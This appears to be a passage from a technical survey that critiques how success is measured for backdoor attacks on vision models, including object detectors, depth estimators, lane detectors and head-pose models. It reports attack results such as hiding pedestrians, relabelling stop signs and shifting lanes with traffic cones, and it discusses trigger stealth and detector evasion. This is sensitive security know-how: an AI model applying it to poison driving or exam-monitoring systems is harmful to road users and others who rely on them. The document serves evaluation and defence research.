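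- If the trigger should create a false object, it is the number of boxes of the attacker's class that appear on triggers, divided by the number of triggers.

The attacks succeeded most often when the goal was to make the detector report an object that wasn't there. With "person" as the chosen class, Chan and colleagues measured an ASR of 95.4% to 98.3% for adding false people, across two detectors and two datasets, and 55.3% to 80.0% for making people disappear. The same trigger made fewer than 5% of people disappear from the output of clean models, so hiding part of the person behind the trigger explains little of the effect.

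A box counts as vanished even if its confidence drops only from just above 0.5 to just below it. Such small drops seem to have been uncommon in these experiments, since the vanished boxes had an average confidence below 0.22, compared with more than 0.75 for boxes of the same class without the trigger.

Raj and Arora (2025) found in *Backdoor Attacks on Open Vocabulary Object Detectors via Multi-Modal Prompt Tuning* that the confidence cut-off can still produce a perfect ASR for an attack that does nothing. They also report average precision (AP), which ranks all boxes of a class by confidence and summarises precision and recall along the ranking. The mean AP over classes is called mAP. In one test on vehicle photographs, a disappearance attack had an ASR of 100%, but the AP for the target class was 78.57 with and without the trigger.

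Raj and Arora suggest that such a model suppresses the target class whether or not the trigger is present. That would normally reduce AP on clean images, yet the original model's AP was almost the same, at 78.5, possibly because AP depends on the order of the confidences, not their size. If the model gave every bus a confidence of 0.4, all would fall below the 0.5 cut-off, but the ranking could be as good as before. Counting only objects the model detects without the trigger would remove these false successes.

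A low mAP on triggered images does not prove that objects have disappeared. *BadDet+* (Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues, 2026) retested UBA, a disappearance attack that its makers had judged by mAP. On the FCOS detector, mAP was only 4.89, but just 28.65% of the objects had vanished. UBA often made detectors return duplicate or phantom boxes near the object, which lower mAP without hiding anything. In contrast, on the DINO detector, mAP was 0.19 and 97.88% of objects had vanished.

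Defences complicate the measurement further because they can also make objects disappear. *ODPure* (Zeng, Duan and colleagues, 2026) uses Chan and colleagues' definition of ASR to test a defence that corrupts an image to break the trigger and then restores the image. In one test against a disappearance attack, blurring alone left an ASR of 34.5% and cut mAP from 78.3 to 42.8. Restoring the image lowered ASR to 30.0% and raised mAP to 51.5. Some of the remaining 30.0% could be objects that the blurring hid.

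### Replacement or a second box

A detector can return two boxes for one object. If a sticker on a stop sign adds a "speed limit" box but the "stop" box remains, the usual attack success rate (ASR) counts the attack as a success, although a vehicle that receives both boxes might still stop.

Chan and colleagues partially checked for this by calculating mAP on triggered images using the original labels, which should be very low if the attacker's class has replaced them. In one attack meant to make the detector label every object as a person, the ASR was 75.7%, but this mAP was still 54.1, compared with 73.2 on clean images. Many original labels had probably survived, but the mAP can't show how many, partly because it also counts low-confidence boxes.

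Dunnett and colleagues measure survival directly with the true detection rate (TDR), the share of triggered objects that the model still detects as their original class. An attacker who wants to change an object's class needs a high ASR and a low TDR. The share of objects that lost their old label and gained the attacker's is at least ASR − TDR and at most the smaller of ASR and 100% − TDR.

The table shows how these limits apply to results for BadDet and BadDet+, Dunnett and colleagues' attack, which changes the training process as well as the data. COCO is a large collection of everyday photographs, and the physical signs are real traffic signs with a trigger attached. All results use an IoU threshold of 0.5.

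| Test and detector | Attack | ASR | TDR | Label replaced (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO, FCOS | BadDet | 99.45% | 75.94% | 23.5–24.1% |
| COCO, Faster R-CNN | BadDet | 99.48% | 44.74% | 54.7–55.3% |
| COCO, DINO | BadDet | 99.26% | 58.34% | 40.9–41.7% |
| COCO, FCOS | BadDet+ | 99.28% | 2.78% | 96.5–97.2% |
| Physical signs, Faster R-CNN | BadDet | 94.06% | 99.01% | 0–1.0% |
| Physical signs, Faster R-CNN | BadDet+ | 89.80% | 26.79% | 63.0–73.2% |
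| Physical signs, YOLOv5 | BadDet | 82.08% | 21.77% | 60.3–78.2% |
| Physical signs, YOLOv5 | BadDet+ | 67.66% | 30.90% | 36.8–67.7% |

On COCO, BadDet's ASR is above 99% for all three detectors, but it replaced the original label on only about a quarter to a little over half of the objects. On physical signs with Faster R-CNN, it replaced almost none, yet a ranking by ASR would put it ahead of BadDet+. BadDet does perform better than BadDet+ on YOLOv5, with both a higher ASR and a lower TDR.

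Dunnett and colleagues attribute the duplicates to how detectors are trained. FCOS and Faster R-CNN learn by matching several predictions to each object, so an attack can suppress one and leave others. DINO and YOLOv5 match one prediction to each object. This explanation fits their tests on traffic signs with software-added triggers in fixed positions, where BadDet's TDR was 34.46% for FCOS and 85.74% for Faster R-CNN but below 6% for DINO and YOLOv5. It fits the COCO results less well, since DINO's TDR was higher than Faster R-CNN's.

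Dunnett and colleagues' definition of TDR includes an IoU threshold but no minimum confidence, so a low-confidence box that remains after the attack might count as much as a high-confidence one. A low TDR can also mean that the model would have missed the object even without the backdoor, so TDR, like ASR, needs a clean-model baseline.

An appendix reports results for BadDet+'s misclassification attack at IoU thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95. Both ASR and TDR were stable up to 0.8 and then fell, so the usual threshold of 0.5 seems a safe choice for this attack. Above 0.8, the falling TDR could easily be mistaken for more complete replacement, but it falls because the leftover boxes no longer fit tightly enough to count. This test doesn't include BadDet, so it is unclear how many of that attack's duplicates would still count at a stricter threshold. It also doesn't cover disappearance attacks,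 where a stricter threshold should raise ASR.

### Comparison with the model's own clean output

In *AnywhereDoor*, Lu, Shan and colleagues (2025) present a backdoor that lets the attacker choose between several goals when using the trigger. They calculate ASR without human labels by running the trojaned model on each image with and without the trigger and comparing the boxes. They count only boxes with a confidence of at least 0.3, and two boxes match if their IoU is above 0.5.

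This changes which objects count as victims. The calculation excludes a car that the model never detects and includes one that it falsely detects in the clean image.

For example, a test set might have 100 labelled cars. Without the trigger, the model finds 80 of them and also reports 10 cars that don't exist. With the trigger, it finds 20 of those 80 and reports no other cars.

| What counts as a success | Calculation | ASR | ASR if the trigger does nothing |
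|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled car not detected with the trigger (Dunnett and colleagues) | 80 / 100 | 80% | 20% |
| Labelled car that the trigger made vanish (Chan and colleagues) | 60 / 100 | 60% | 0% |
| Box in the clean output that vanished (Lu and colleagues) | 70 / 90 | 78% | 0% |

Chan and colleagues' rule could never exceed 80% here, because the model only finds 80 cars to begin with. Lu and colleagues' rule can reach 100% for any model, which makes it better for comparing detectors of different accuracy. But a detector that finds very few objects could get a perfect score from a few boxes, so the number of boxes matters too. Lu and colleagues' rule also needs a clean-model baseline.

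Some of Lu and colleagues' success conditions are looser than their names imply. They describe success in untargeted misclassification as a change to any wrong class, but their algorithm counts a success whenever the triggered output has no matching box of the same class. An attack that erased every object would therefore have a misclassification success rate of 100% without changing any object's class.

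In the paper's tests of defences, removing parts of the trojaned network cut its mAP on clean images from 53.1 to 18.3 and the ASR for targeted misclassification from 80.6% to 9.1%, but the untargeted rate fell only from 97.8% to 90.0%. The untargeted rate may have stayed high because every lost box counts as misclassified, and a badly damaged detector probably loses or moves many boxes when an image changes slightly.

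For targeted misclassification, success requires a box of the attacker's class that overlaps the original. The original box may remain, so this ASR has the duplicate problem that TDR addresses. The box of the attacker's class could also have been there already. If the goal is to turn people into motorbikes, a rider whose box overlaps the motorbike's by more than 0.5 counts as a success even if the trigger has no effect. Lu and colleagues included both classes in their tests but don't report how often this happened.

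### Counting images instead of boxes

*DETOUR* (Liu, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) compares triggered outputs with the correct labels, but its formulas count each image as a single success or failure. A misclassification attack succeeds if at least one object gets the wrong class. A disappearance attack succeeds only if no box matches any object of the chosen class. In an image with ten cars, relabelling one car would therefore count as a success, while erasing nine would count as a failure. If success were measured per box, the rates would be 10% and 90%.

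An image that contains no object of the chosen class automatically meets the disappearance condition, so the test set must exclude such images. It is also somewhat unclear whether ASR counts images or objects, because Liu and colleagues elsewhere describe it as a percentage of objects.

For video, *CIS-BA* (2025) measures the share of frames in which the model misses or misclassifies a person, and separately counts frames that trigger the attack by mistake. The share of failed frames doesn't show whether the failures were consecutive, although missing a person for two seconds straight is probably more dangerous than missing them in the same number of scattered frames.

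Papers differ most in how they score attacks that make a detector report objects that aren't there. Liu and colleagues count an image as a success if it has at least one box that matches no real object, wherever it appears. Raj and Arora require a box of the attacker's class whose IoU with a 200 by 200 pixel square centred on the trigger is above 0.5. Lu and colleagues only check whether the number of boxes in the image has gone up, so a trigger that erased two cars and added two false ones would count as a failure.

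A stricter IoU threshold lowers the success rate that Raj and Arora measure but raises the one that Liu and colleagues measure. At a threshold of 0.75, the box in the opening example, 20 pixels away from a real car, would count as an invented object under Liu and colleagues' rule.

The IoU threshold behind DETOUR's success rates is unclear because Liu and colleagues give it only as a symbol in their formulas. They list four IoU settings for their main results but report only three, all for mAP on clean images. The clean model's mAP was 72.24 at a threshold of 0.5, 57.02 at 0.75, and 53.75 averaged over thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95. The DETOUR model that detects nonexistent objects of any class scored 64.44, 46.97 and 44.82. Its loss was larger at 0.75 (10.1 points) than at 0.5 (7.8 points), so this backdoor may also have made the remaining boxes less precise. The other five DETOUR models lost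 at most 2.2 points at 0.5 and 3.2 at 0.75.

### Moving the trigger

A sticker in the real world can appear anywhere in the camera's view. Liu and colleagues therefore measure what they call the trigger radiating effect (TRE), which is the average ASR over n trigger positions:

TRE = (ASR₁ + ASR₂ + … + ASRₙ) / n

The evaluation moves the trigger across a 640 by 640 pixel image in steps of 50 pixels, which gives 144 positions. The table compares DETOUR, which varies the trigger's position during training, with a BadNets-style attack that always uses the top-left corner. ASR is measured with the trigger in that corner.

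| Attacker's goal | BadNets: ASR | BadNets: TRE | DETOUR: ASR | DETOUR: TRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change objects to "person" | 85.23% | 4.45% | 84.72% | 82.60% |
| Remove one class | 99.55% | 9.72% | 99.78% | 99.41% |
| Invent objects of one class | 100.00% | 27.40% | 100.00% | 99.60% |
| Invent objects of any class | 100.00% | 58.25% | 99.74% | 96.85% |

The two attacks have almost the same ASR, but only DETOUR works across the whole image. For changing objects to "person", BadNets has a TRE of 4.45%. An attack would get the same TRE if it worked as well at seven or eight of the 144 positions as it does in the corner, and failed at all the others.

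The backdoor may contribute little to the BadNets attack's higher TRE for invented objects. One false box counts as success, and ordinary detectors also produce false boxes on busy photographs. This explanation is consistent with TRE being highest when a false box of any class counts. Liu and colleagues give no success rates for a clean model, so it is unknown how much these ordinary mistakes raise TRE.

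TRE also depends on which positions the evaluator includes, so two TRE values are comparable only if they use the same grid of positions. In an earlier experiment with a trigger trained in the top-left corner, Liu and colleagues measured a TRE of 5.9% over the whole image and about 83% over a small area near that corner. Because TRE is an average, it can also hide positions where the trigger fails. Heat maps of ASR by position, which Liu and colleagues provide for their preliminary experiments, would show those positions.

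## How is success measured when the output is a depth map, a lane or an image?

A depth model predicts a distance for every pixel on a continuous scale. If the attacker wants a car to appear 40 metres away and the model predicts 39.7, attack success rate (ASR) would count the attack as a failure unless it allowed some tolerance. IoU compares regions, so it needs a threshold for how much a pixel's depth must change before that pixel counts as part of the changed region.

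Suppose an evaluator marks every pixel whose predicted depth changes by more than 1 metre when the trigger appears, then calculates the change IoU between those pixels and the car. An attack that changes the whole car's predicted depth from 10 to 12 metres, and changes nothing else, scores 1. An attack that changes it from 10 to 40 metres also scores 1, although only the second is likely to stop a following vehicle from braking.

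A fixed threshold also treats near and far pixels differently. If a trigger raises every depth by 2%, a wall 80 metres away moves by 1.6 metres and counts as changed, while a car 10 metres away moves by 0.2 metres and does not. A relative threshold fixes this, but it ignores how far past the threshold a pixel's depth has moved.

### Depth maps

Guo and colleagues use a relative threshold to score BadDepth, their attack that removes the car ahead from the depth map. The measure, d1, is the share of pixels whose predicted depth is within a factor of 1.25 of the true depth. They calculate it only on the attacked region, where a low value means success. In tests without changes in viewpoint or weather, d1 ranged from 0.167 to 0.329 across the four models, so about 67% to 83% of the region's pixels fell outside the threshold.

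This works like an untargeted success rate, since any sufficiently wrong depth counts. For example, a car might be 10 metres away when an attacker wants it to appear 40 metres away. The last column of the table rescales the result as 1 − |output − 40| / 30, so 0 means no closer to the target than before the attack and 1 means exactly on target.

| Depth the model returns | Changed by more than 1 m? | Wrong according to d1? | Progress towards the target |
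|---|---|---|---|
| 5 m | Yes | Yes | −0.17 |
| 12 m | Yes | No | 0.07 |
| 25 m | Yes | Yes | 0.50 |
| 40 m | Yes | Yes | 1.00 |
| 70 m | Yes | Yes | 0.00 |

Only the last column separates the attacker's intended result from an overshoot or a move in the wrong direction.

BadDepth's target is unclear. The printed formula gives the car's pixels a depth of zero, but the overview describes using another model to fill in the masked area. An obstacle at zero distance and open road would have opposite effects on a driving system, but d1 would be low for both.

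A lower d1 is not always better for the attacker, either. Suppose a camera is 1.5 metres above a flat road, and the rear of the car ahead is a flat rectangle 1.5 metres high that reaches the ground. If the car were gone, a line of sight that had met it 0.3 metres above the road would meet the road 1.25 times as far away. Below that height the ratio is smaller, so d1 would still count the road's depth as correct. That is the bottom fifth of the car's rear, so a perfect disappearance would leave d1 at about 0.20, whatever the distance to the car. A score of 0.167 could come from a model that predicted depths even greater than those of the road behind the car.

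Guo and colleagues give no d1 for a clean model on the same region of the same triggered images. This is a particular problem in their weather tests, because fog can spoil a depth estimate without any backdoor. BadDepth had a d1 of 0.331 on the BTS model in fog, and fog may have caused an unknown part of that error. Guo and colleagues also rely on example pictures, not a score, to show that the rest of a triggered depth map stays correct.

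The tests with a printed trigger on a real car had no true depths, so the measure was the difference between the object's depth with and without the trigger. This was 10.23 to 13.86 in ordinary conditions and 6.63 to 10.24 in simulated frost, with no unit given. Unlike d1, this difference reflects the size of the change. But if the unit is metres, a difference of 10 would triple the apparent distance of a car 5 metres away and add only a sixth to that of a car 60 metres away.

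*Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth* (2026), which studies an attack on the camera instead of the model, measures how much the relative depth error rises under attack. It subtracts the error on clean images so that the model's ordinary mistakes don't count. If relative error ignores the direction of the mistake, it gives higher scores to attacks that push objects away, because errors towards the camera can never exceed 100%. For example, placing a 10-metre car at 1 metre is an error of 90%, while placing it at 40 metres is an error of 300%.

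### Degradation of a task's own score

*Context is the Key* (Abad, Picek and colleagues, 2024) attacks a vision transformer that can do several tasks. The user supplies an example, such as a noisy photograph with its clean version, and a new photograph. The model infers the task from the example and returns an image, such as a denoised photograph, a depth map or a segmentation map. The trigger is a green square covering 10% of the new photograph, and the attacker wants a completely green output.

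They reject ASR because an output image can be more or less close to the correct one instead of simply right or wrong. In its place they measure how much the usual score for each task gets worse:

degradation = (clean model's score without the trigger − backdoored model's score with it) / clean model's score without the trigger × 100%

The sign of the result flips for error metrics, where a higher value is worse. The table gives degradation as a positive number throughout and covers a model backdoored using only segmentation examples. RMSE is root-mean-square error. PSNR (peak signal-to-noise ratio) expresses pixel error in decibels, and SSIM (structural similarity) compares local brightness, contrast and structure. Both are higher for more similar images.

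| Task and score | Clean model, no trigger | Backdoored model, trigger | Degradation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Segmentation, mIoU | 0.49 | 0.05 | 89.80% |
| Depth, d1 | 0.95 | 0.56 | 41.05% |
| Depth, RMSE | 0.28 | 1.10 | 292.86% |
| Depth, mean relative error | 0.08 | 0.43 | 437.50% |
| Brightening dark photographs, PSNR | 22.26 | 14.95 | 32.84% |
| Brightening dark photographs, SSIM | 0.80 | 0.60 | 25.00% |

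The abstract gives the first result as 89.90%, but the scores support 89.80%.

The three depth rows measure the same outputs. The mIoU and d1 cannot fall below zero, so they can lose at most 100%, but errors have no upper limit. The RMSE rose by 0.82, which is 293% of its original value. The 13-fold degradation in the abstract's headline also comes from an error metric. In another model, the relative depth error rose from 0.08 to 1.17, or by 1,362.50%, while the segmentation mIoU fell by only 36.73%.

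Dividing by the new error instead of the old one would keep the result below 100%, but the depth rows would still give three different percentages: 41%, 75% and 81%. A small starting error also makes the percentage sensitive to rounding. With a starting error of 0.08, each additional 0.01 of error adds 12.5 percentage points.

The maximum possible degradation also differs between tasks, because a perfect attack would not bring every score to zero. Abad and colleagues suggest that segmentation is more vulnerable than other tasks because its degradation is higher. But if the green image differs from the correct photograph by a root-mean-square error of half the brightness range, its PSNR is 6.0 decibels. From a baseline of 22.26, that is a degradation of only 73%, even though the attacker got exactly the intended image. An all-green segmentation map would have an mIoU close to zero, so its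 degradation would be close to 100%.

The formula also counts damage that occurs without the trigger as part of the trigger's effect, because its baseline is a different model. In one experiment, Abad and colleagues inserted the backdoor through a new task, colourising black-and-white photographs, and poisoned all of that task's training examples. The relative depth error was 0.37 both with and without the trigger, but the formula gave a degradation of 362.5%. Comparing the backdoored model's error with and without the trigger would have given zero.

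Abad and colleagues seem to use that comparison in one place. They tested a model backdoored on dark photographs, using 485 different examples as prompts, and report degradations of 65.90% to 67.27%. These percentages fit a baseline of 22.00, the backdoored model's own clean PSNR, rather than the clean model's 22.26. The triggered PSNR here was between 7.2 and 7.5, but their main results give 12.84 for apparently the same attack. They do not explain this difference, which is far larger than the effect of changing the prompt.

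### The 30% threshold

Judging success from a degradation score requires a threshold, and Abad and colleagues propose that a fall of more than 30% could count as a successful attack. They reason that an output image may be passed to another system, such as a classifier, and that the attack succeeds if that system can no longer use the image.

To find the threshold, they blended test images from CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, with a plain green image and measured a classifier's accuracy as the share of green increased. Accuracy fell from 72.63% to about 50% when the blend was 40% green. At that point SSIM was about 0.70, 30% below a perfect 1, and they report a 35.71% fall in PSNR.

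The PSNR figure has no clear meaning. An unblended image is identical to the original, so its PSNR is infinite, as Abad and colleagues note themselves. No finite value is a particular percentage below infinity, so they must have started from some other value, which they do not give. The choice matters a great deal. Suppose the green image again differs from the photograph by half the brightness range. At 40% green, the PSNR would be 14.0 decibels:

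| Starting point | PSNR at the start | Fall by 40% green |
|---|---|---|
| 20% green | 20.0 | 30% |
| 10% green | 26.0 | 46% |
| 1% green | 46.0 | 70% |

Percentage falls in PSNR are hard to compare because decibels are logarithmic. A fall from 40 to 20 decibels and a fall from 20 to 10 are both 50%, but the root-mean-square error grows tenfold in the first case and about threefold in the second.

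The accuracy result is also a weak basis for a threshold. A classifier that is right half the time among 100 classes is worse than before but far better than guessing, which would be right 1% of the time. Accuracy fell gradually, so another evaluator could reasonably have set the threshold at 20% or 50% green.

The experiment gives no evidence that 30% is the right threshold for mIoU. In the earlier street scene, erasing every car lowered the mIoU of a 19-class model by only about 6%, so the rule would count that attack as a failure. It would count an attack that lowered the IoU of every class by 30% as a success, even if the model still recognised most of each car.

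The threshold seems too low for depth error. A 30% increase would raise the RMSE in the table from 0.28 to 0.36. The scenes are indoor rooms and depth is presumably in metres, so the typical error would grow by about 8 centimetres. That might matter to a robot reaching for a cup, but it is far from the green image the attacker wanted.

The rule can also give conflicting results for the same images. In the table above, the attack on dark photographs succeeds by PSNR (32.84%) but fails by SSIM (25.00%). A model can even meet the rule on clean images, with no trigger. After Abad and colleagues backdoored one model on two tasks in turn, its PSNR for removing rain from photographs fell by 41.80% on such images.

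An attack can defeat a classifier with very little visible change to the image. Jiang and colleagues trained image-denoising models to return a normal-looking photograph containing a faint adversarial pattern that makes a separate, untampered classifier choose the wrong label. They measured this attack by ASR because the final output is again a label. If the effect on the next system matters most, measuring that system's failures directly is better than inferring them from a fall in SSIM, though the result applies only to the systems tested.

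### Distance to the attacker's image

Degradation measures distance from the correct output, so it doesn't distinguish the attacker's target image from any other ruined one. Suppose the correct image is uniformly mid-grey and the attacker wants a black one. A black output and a white output are equally far from grey, so both have a PSNR of 6.0 decibels against the correct image. The PSNR against the attacker's black image is infinite for the black output and 0 decibels for the white one.

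An mIoU of 0.05 is therefore strong evidence that the segmentation map is useless, but not that it matches the green image. Abad and colleagues stopped training once the backdoor's loss on test images fell below 0.1, which suggests that the outputs came close to the green image. A published similarity score would have shown how close they were.

The same gap affects their test of a defence. After they retrained the model on the full segmentation dataset, the degradation was still 73.47%. A defender would want to know whether the model still returned mostly green images or whether the retraining had broken the link to green and left some other damage, but the degradation figure doesn't distinguish between the two.

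For their main attack, Jiang and colleagues measure distance to the target by calculating the SSIM between the triggered output and the attacker's chosen picture. They also calculate the SSIM between the output on clean images and the correct result. In one setting with the denoising model DPIR, a patch trigger had an almost perfect target SSIM of 0.9992, but the clean-image SSIM fell from 0.8936 to 0.7440. In the same setting, their optimised trigger scored 0.9936 on the target and 0.8961 on clean images, so the output closely matched the target without harming normal use.

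They also rank the attacks by the sum of the two scores, which hides the trade-off between them. Two versions of an attack on another denoising model, SCUNet, had totals of 1.654 and 1.657. The first scored 0.756 on clean images and 0.898 on the target, and the second scored 0.672 and 0.985. SCUNet without a backdoor scores 0.884 on clean images, so an attacker who feared detection would prefer the first version, which is much closer to that score.

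A target score needs a baseline because unrelated images can have an SSIM above zero. The right baseline here is the SSIM between the target and a clean model's output on the same triggered images. An evaluator should also report the distance from the correct image, since a target that barely differs from it is easy to reach.

### Lanes

A lane detector returns the boundaries of each lane as a series of points. In *Physical Backdoor Attacks to Lane Detection Systems in Autonomous Driving*, Han, Xu and colleagues (2022) used two traffic cones as a trigger to make a vehicle follow the wrong path. They found that ASR did not reflect how well the attack worked.

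Han and colleagues' version of ASR uses two thresholds. A predicted point is correct if it lies within the first threshold, a set distance from the true boundary. The evaluator calculates the share of correct points on each boundary with and without the trigger, and the attack on an image counts as a success if the relative drop meets the second threshold. The resulting rates were very low, although they inspected the outputs and judged that most of the attacks had worked. They blame the low rates on having to choose a threshold in advance and on including every lane boundary in the calculation when the attack affects only the vehicle's own lane.

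The second problem comes from this formula rather than from success rates in general. If an image has four boundaries and the attack moves only the two beside the vehicle, half of the boundaries counted are ones the attacker wanted to leave alone. Pixel ASR avoids this by counting only victim pixels, and a lane score could count only the boundaries under attack. The paper's introduction also gives a success rate of about 96%, which does not fit the low rates in its appendix.

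Han and colleagues replaced ASR with the rotation angle, which is the angle between two lines drawn from the vehicle's position, one to the correct destination and one to the predicted destination. Each destination is the midpoint between the far ends of the two lane boundaries. The table gives averages over 50 images, and for the backdoored models also over five amounts of poisoned training data.

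| Lane detector | Clean model, trigger | Backdoored model, no trigger | Backdoored model, trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCNN | 1.2° | 0.8° | 23.1° |
| LaneATT | 0.9° | 0.6° | 25.7° |
| UltraFast | 0.8° | 0.5° | 18.5° |
| PolyLaneNet | 3.1° | 2.7° | 24.0° |

The clean models' results show that the cones alone don't confuse the detectors. The angle also relates more directly to where the vehicle would go than a share of points does. But the detectors return positions in the image, so the angle is presumably measured in the image too, and the vehicle might not turn by 23 degrees. The formula doesn't distinguish left from right. An average of 23 degrees could come from an attack that shifts the predicted direction by about 23 degrees in every image, or from one that shifts it by 46 degrees in half of the images and fails on the rest. If the attack makes the lane vanish from the output, there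 is no predicted destination and the angle is undefined.

*Towards Robust Physical-world Backdoor Attacks on Lane Detection* (2024) raises a different objection, that a larger angle does not mean the output is closer to what the attacker wanted. It returns to ASR but redefines it as the share of points on the attacker's target lanes that the model predicts to within 20 pixels. In the main tests, the attacker wants every lane to move sideways by 60 pixels.

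A model that ignored the trigger would be 60 pixels off target and should score close to zero. But a BadNets-style attack on PolyLaneNet scored between 52.60% and 52.91% in the standard test and in all eight tests with a changed trigger or weather, and many weak results for the other detectors are also near 53%. A model that ignores the trigger therefore seems to score about 53%, possibly because the calculation counts as matches the places where neither the target nor the prediction has a lane point.

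If 53% is the floor, many of the results look weaker. The paper's own attack, BadLANE, scored 71.49% on one detector when the trigger moved, which is about 39% on a scale where 53% becomes 0 and 100% stays the same. A clean model's score on the same images would establish the floor, but the main results do not include one.

The floor is even higher when the attacker wants curved lanes to become straight. Four different attacks on LaneATT scored between 93.16% and 93.32%, and the paper suggests that the target may overlap heavily with the normal prediction. When the attacker wanted the lanes to disappear, the same attacks scored between 21.26% and 96.87%.

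*Towards Stealthy and Effective Backdoor Attacks on Lane Detection* (Liao, Cao and colleagues, 2025) keeps the 20-pixel rule for lanes that shift or rotate and uses the share of vanished lanes for disappearance. It averages the three rates, although one counts lanes and the others count points. On real roads, with cones as the trigger, it reports an ASR of 57% for shifted lanes, which fell to 45–49% after rain, blur or occlusion was added to the images. The paper calls these drops slight, but if this ASR was calculated with the 20-pixel rule and had a floor near 50%, they could represent the whole effect of the backdoor.

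### Head poses

A tolerance works well when the attacker's goal is a range. Gulyás (2025), in *Manipulating Head Pose Estimation Models*, studied models that estimate three angles of a person's head from a photograph. Software that monitors online exams could use such a model to flag students who look away, so the attacker wants everyone to appear to face forward. Gulyás counts a prediction as forward-facing if all three angles are within 10 degrees of zero, and defines ASR as the share of triggered images that the model predicts as forward-facing.

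About 27% of the images in the dataset already show a forward-facing head, so ASR would be well above zero even without an attack. The poisoned misclassification rate corrects for this, much like the corrected ASR for classifiers. It is the share of images of people facing elsewhere whose prediction moves into the forward-facing range when the trigger appears. In one test with a faint trigger, ASR was 28.38% but the poisoned misclassification rate was only 3.94%, so the attack had almost no effect. In another test, with the range widened to 15 degrees, ASR was 85.97% and the poisoned misclassification rate was 63.67%.

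Like the corrected ASR, the misclassification rate depends on the model's ordinary accuracy. Several of Gulyás's attacks had an ASR of 100% but a misclassification rate of about 91%, because the model already placed the other 9% of inputs in the range without the trigger.

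## What else must be measured to judge a backdoor's quality?

An attack can score perfectly on triggered images and still be a poor backdoor. It may activate when the trigger is absent, the trigger may be easy to notice, or a defence may stop the attack. Outputs on triggered images don't reveal these problems, so each needs a separate test.

### False activation

Accuracy on clean images is only a rough check for accidental activation, because ordinary test images rarely contain anything that resembles the trigger. Images that nearly match the trigger are a harder test. In *CIS-BA*, an attack on object detectors, the trigger is a person holding an umbrella overhead. The top of the person's bounding box must lie between the top and bottom of the umbrella's box, and the sides of the person's box must lie within the umbrella's width. Someone carrying a closed umbrella at their side would be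 a near miss and should not set off the backdoor.

*CIS-BA* defines the false trigger rate (FTR) as the share of negative frames in which the attack occurs anyway. A negative frame shows a person and an umbrella whose positions break the rule. The table gives results for three videos in which the arrangement keeps changing:

| Detector and attack | ASR, average | FTR, average | FTR, worst video |
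|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3, person becomes stop sign | 97.96% | 1.13% | 1.47% |
| YOLOv3, person disappears | 95.38% | 0.47% | 1.40% |
| YOLOv8, person becomes stop sign | 96.56% | 3.92% | 10.99% |
| YOLOv8, person disappears | 95.94% | 1.62% | 4.47% |

The same video had the highest FTR and the lowest ASR in all four rows. *CIS-BA* attributes both results to frames where the umbrella is almost, or only just, in the right position. FTR therefore depends heavily on how many borderline frames the evaluator films, and the same model would have a lower FTR in a test without any.

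The negative frames total only 53 seconds of footage. The 10.99% comes from about 90 frames, or a second and a half of video, so it could reflect one brief failure. *CIS-BA* also gives no FTR for a clean model. Detectors sometimes miss people even without a backdoor, which could explain part of the FTR for disappearance. They presumably seldom mistake a person for a stop sign, so the FTR for that error is better evidence of accidental activation.

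Even a low FTR can mean many accidental activations if near misses are common. Suppose a camera films 100 frames with the trigger and 1,000 with near misses. At YOLOv8's average rates for the stop-sign attack, the backdoor would fire in about 97 of the trigger frames and 39 of the near misses, so 29% of its activations would be accidental. This would worry an attacker because each accidental activation gives someone a chance to discover the backdoor.

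### Visibility of the trigger

Evaluators usually measure visibility by comparing an input image with and without the trigger. They use PSNR and SSIM, which the previous section applied to outputs, and a third measure called LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity). PSNR is calculated from the root-mean-square difference between the pixels (RMSE) and the maximum brightness M, usually 255:

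PSNR = 20 log₁₀(M / RMSE)

At a PSNR of 30 decibels, pixels differ by about 8 brightness levels out of 255. LPIPS measures how much a trained neural network's internal responses to the two images differ. Unlike PSNR and SSIM, LPIPS is lower for more similar images.

Lin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *IU*, attacked image classifiers with 1,000 classes, using a different faint pattern to force each class. They trained the patterns to stay above a chosen PSNR, then measured the average ASR:

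| PSNR threshold | ASR | SSIM | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 | 93.1% | 0.694 | 0.414 |
| 28 | 92.0% | 0.785 | 0.319 |
| 30 | 91.3% | 0.895 | 0.280 |
| 32 | 83.4% | 0.897 | 0.235 |
| 34 | 82.0% | 0.906 | 0.191 |

Hiding the trigger better lowered ASR by 11 points, and nearly 8 of those points were lost between 30 and 32 decibels. The smaller changes may be noise, since the paper reports ASRs of 91.3%, 92.7% and 93.8% for what appear to be the same settings.

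PSNR, SSIM and LPIPS can disagree. An older attack that Lin, Chen and colleagues used for comparison had a PSNR of 19.3 decibels, far worse than any of their own patterns. But its SSIM of 0.824 and LPIPS of 0.297 were better than those of their patterns at 26 and 28 decibels. PSNR depends only on the size of the pixel differences, so it can fail to reflect how much faint noise disturbs an image's texture. Their patterns were also trained to meet a PSNR requirement, so SSIM and LPIPS are more independent checks.

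PSNR is especially misleading for small, obvious triggers because it averages error over the whole image. Lan and colleagues' Hello Kitty trigger covers about 0.6% of a street scene. If its pixels differed from the wall behind it by half the brightness range, the PSNR would be 28.4 decibels, better than the 26 decibels of a barely visible pattern.

A physical trigger can be visible as long as it looks ordinary. The attacker in *CIS-BA* changes only the labels of existing training photographs, so there are no altered pixels to measure. PSNR, SSIM and LPIPS don't measure whether a person under an umbrella looks suspicious, so an evaluator would have to ask people.

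The number of triggers can matter more than their strength. In Zhang and colleagues' sidewalk-to-road attack, halving trigger intensity lowered ASR from 93.15% to 90.83%. Using one trigger instead of five lowered it to 48.64%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that several triggers work better because they cover more of a large region such as a sidewalk.

A trigger that people can't see may still be easy for software to find. Abad and colleagues give the example of WaNet, which slightly warps an image. The warping is hard to see, but it stands out in the model's internal features. Another attack, Adap-blend, is visible in the image but doesn't stand out in the features.

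A backdoor can be detectable even when a detector's AUC is well below 0.5. Lin, Chen and colleagues tested a detector called IBD-PSC on a model with 0.16% of its training data poisoned, got an AUC of 0.27 and concluded that the attack was undetectable. Guessing would give 0.5, so the detector tended to rate triggered images as less suspicious than clean ones. Reversing its ranking would give an AUC of 0.73, which means that its scores do help distinguish the two.

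### Scores after a defence

*RePAIR* presents a defence that corrects a segmentation model's output without retraining it, and compares this defence with several older ones. It reports ASR, mIoU-A and mIoU-B; the last two are other names for PBA and CBA. The table covers eight attacks on Cityscapes, and the average ASRs are calculated from the results for each attack.

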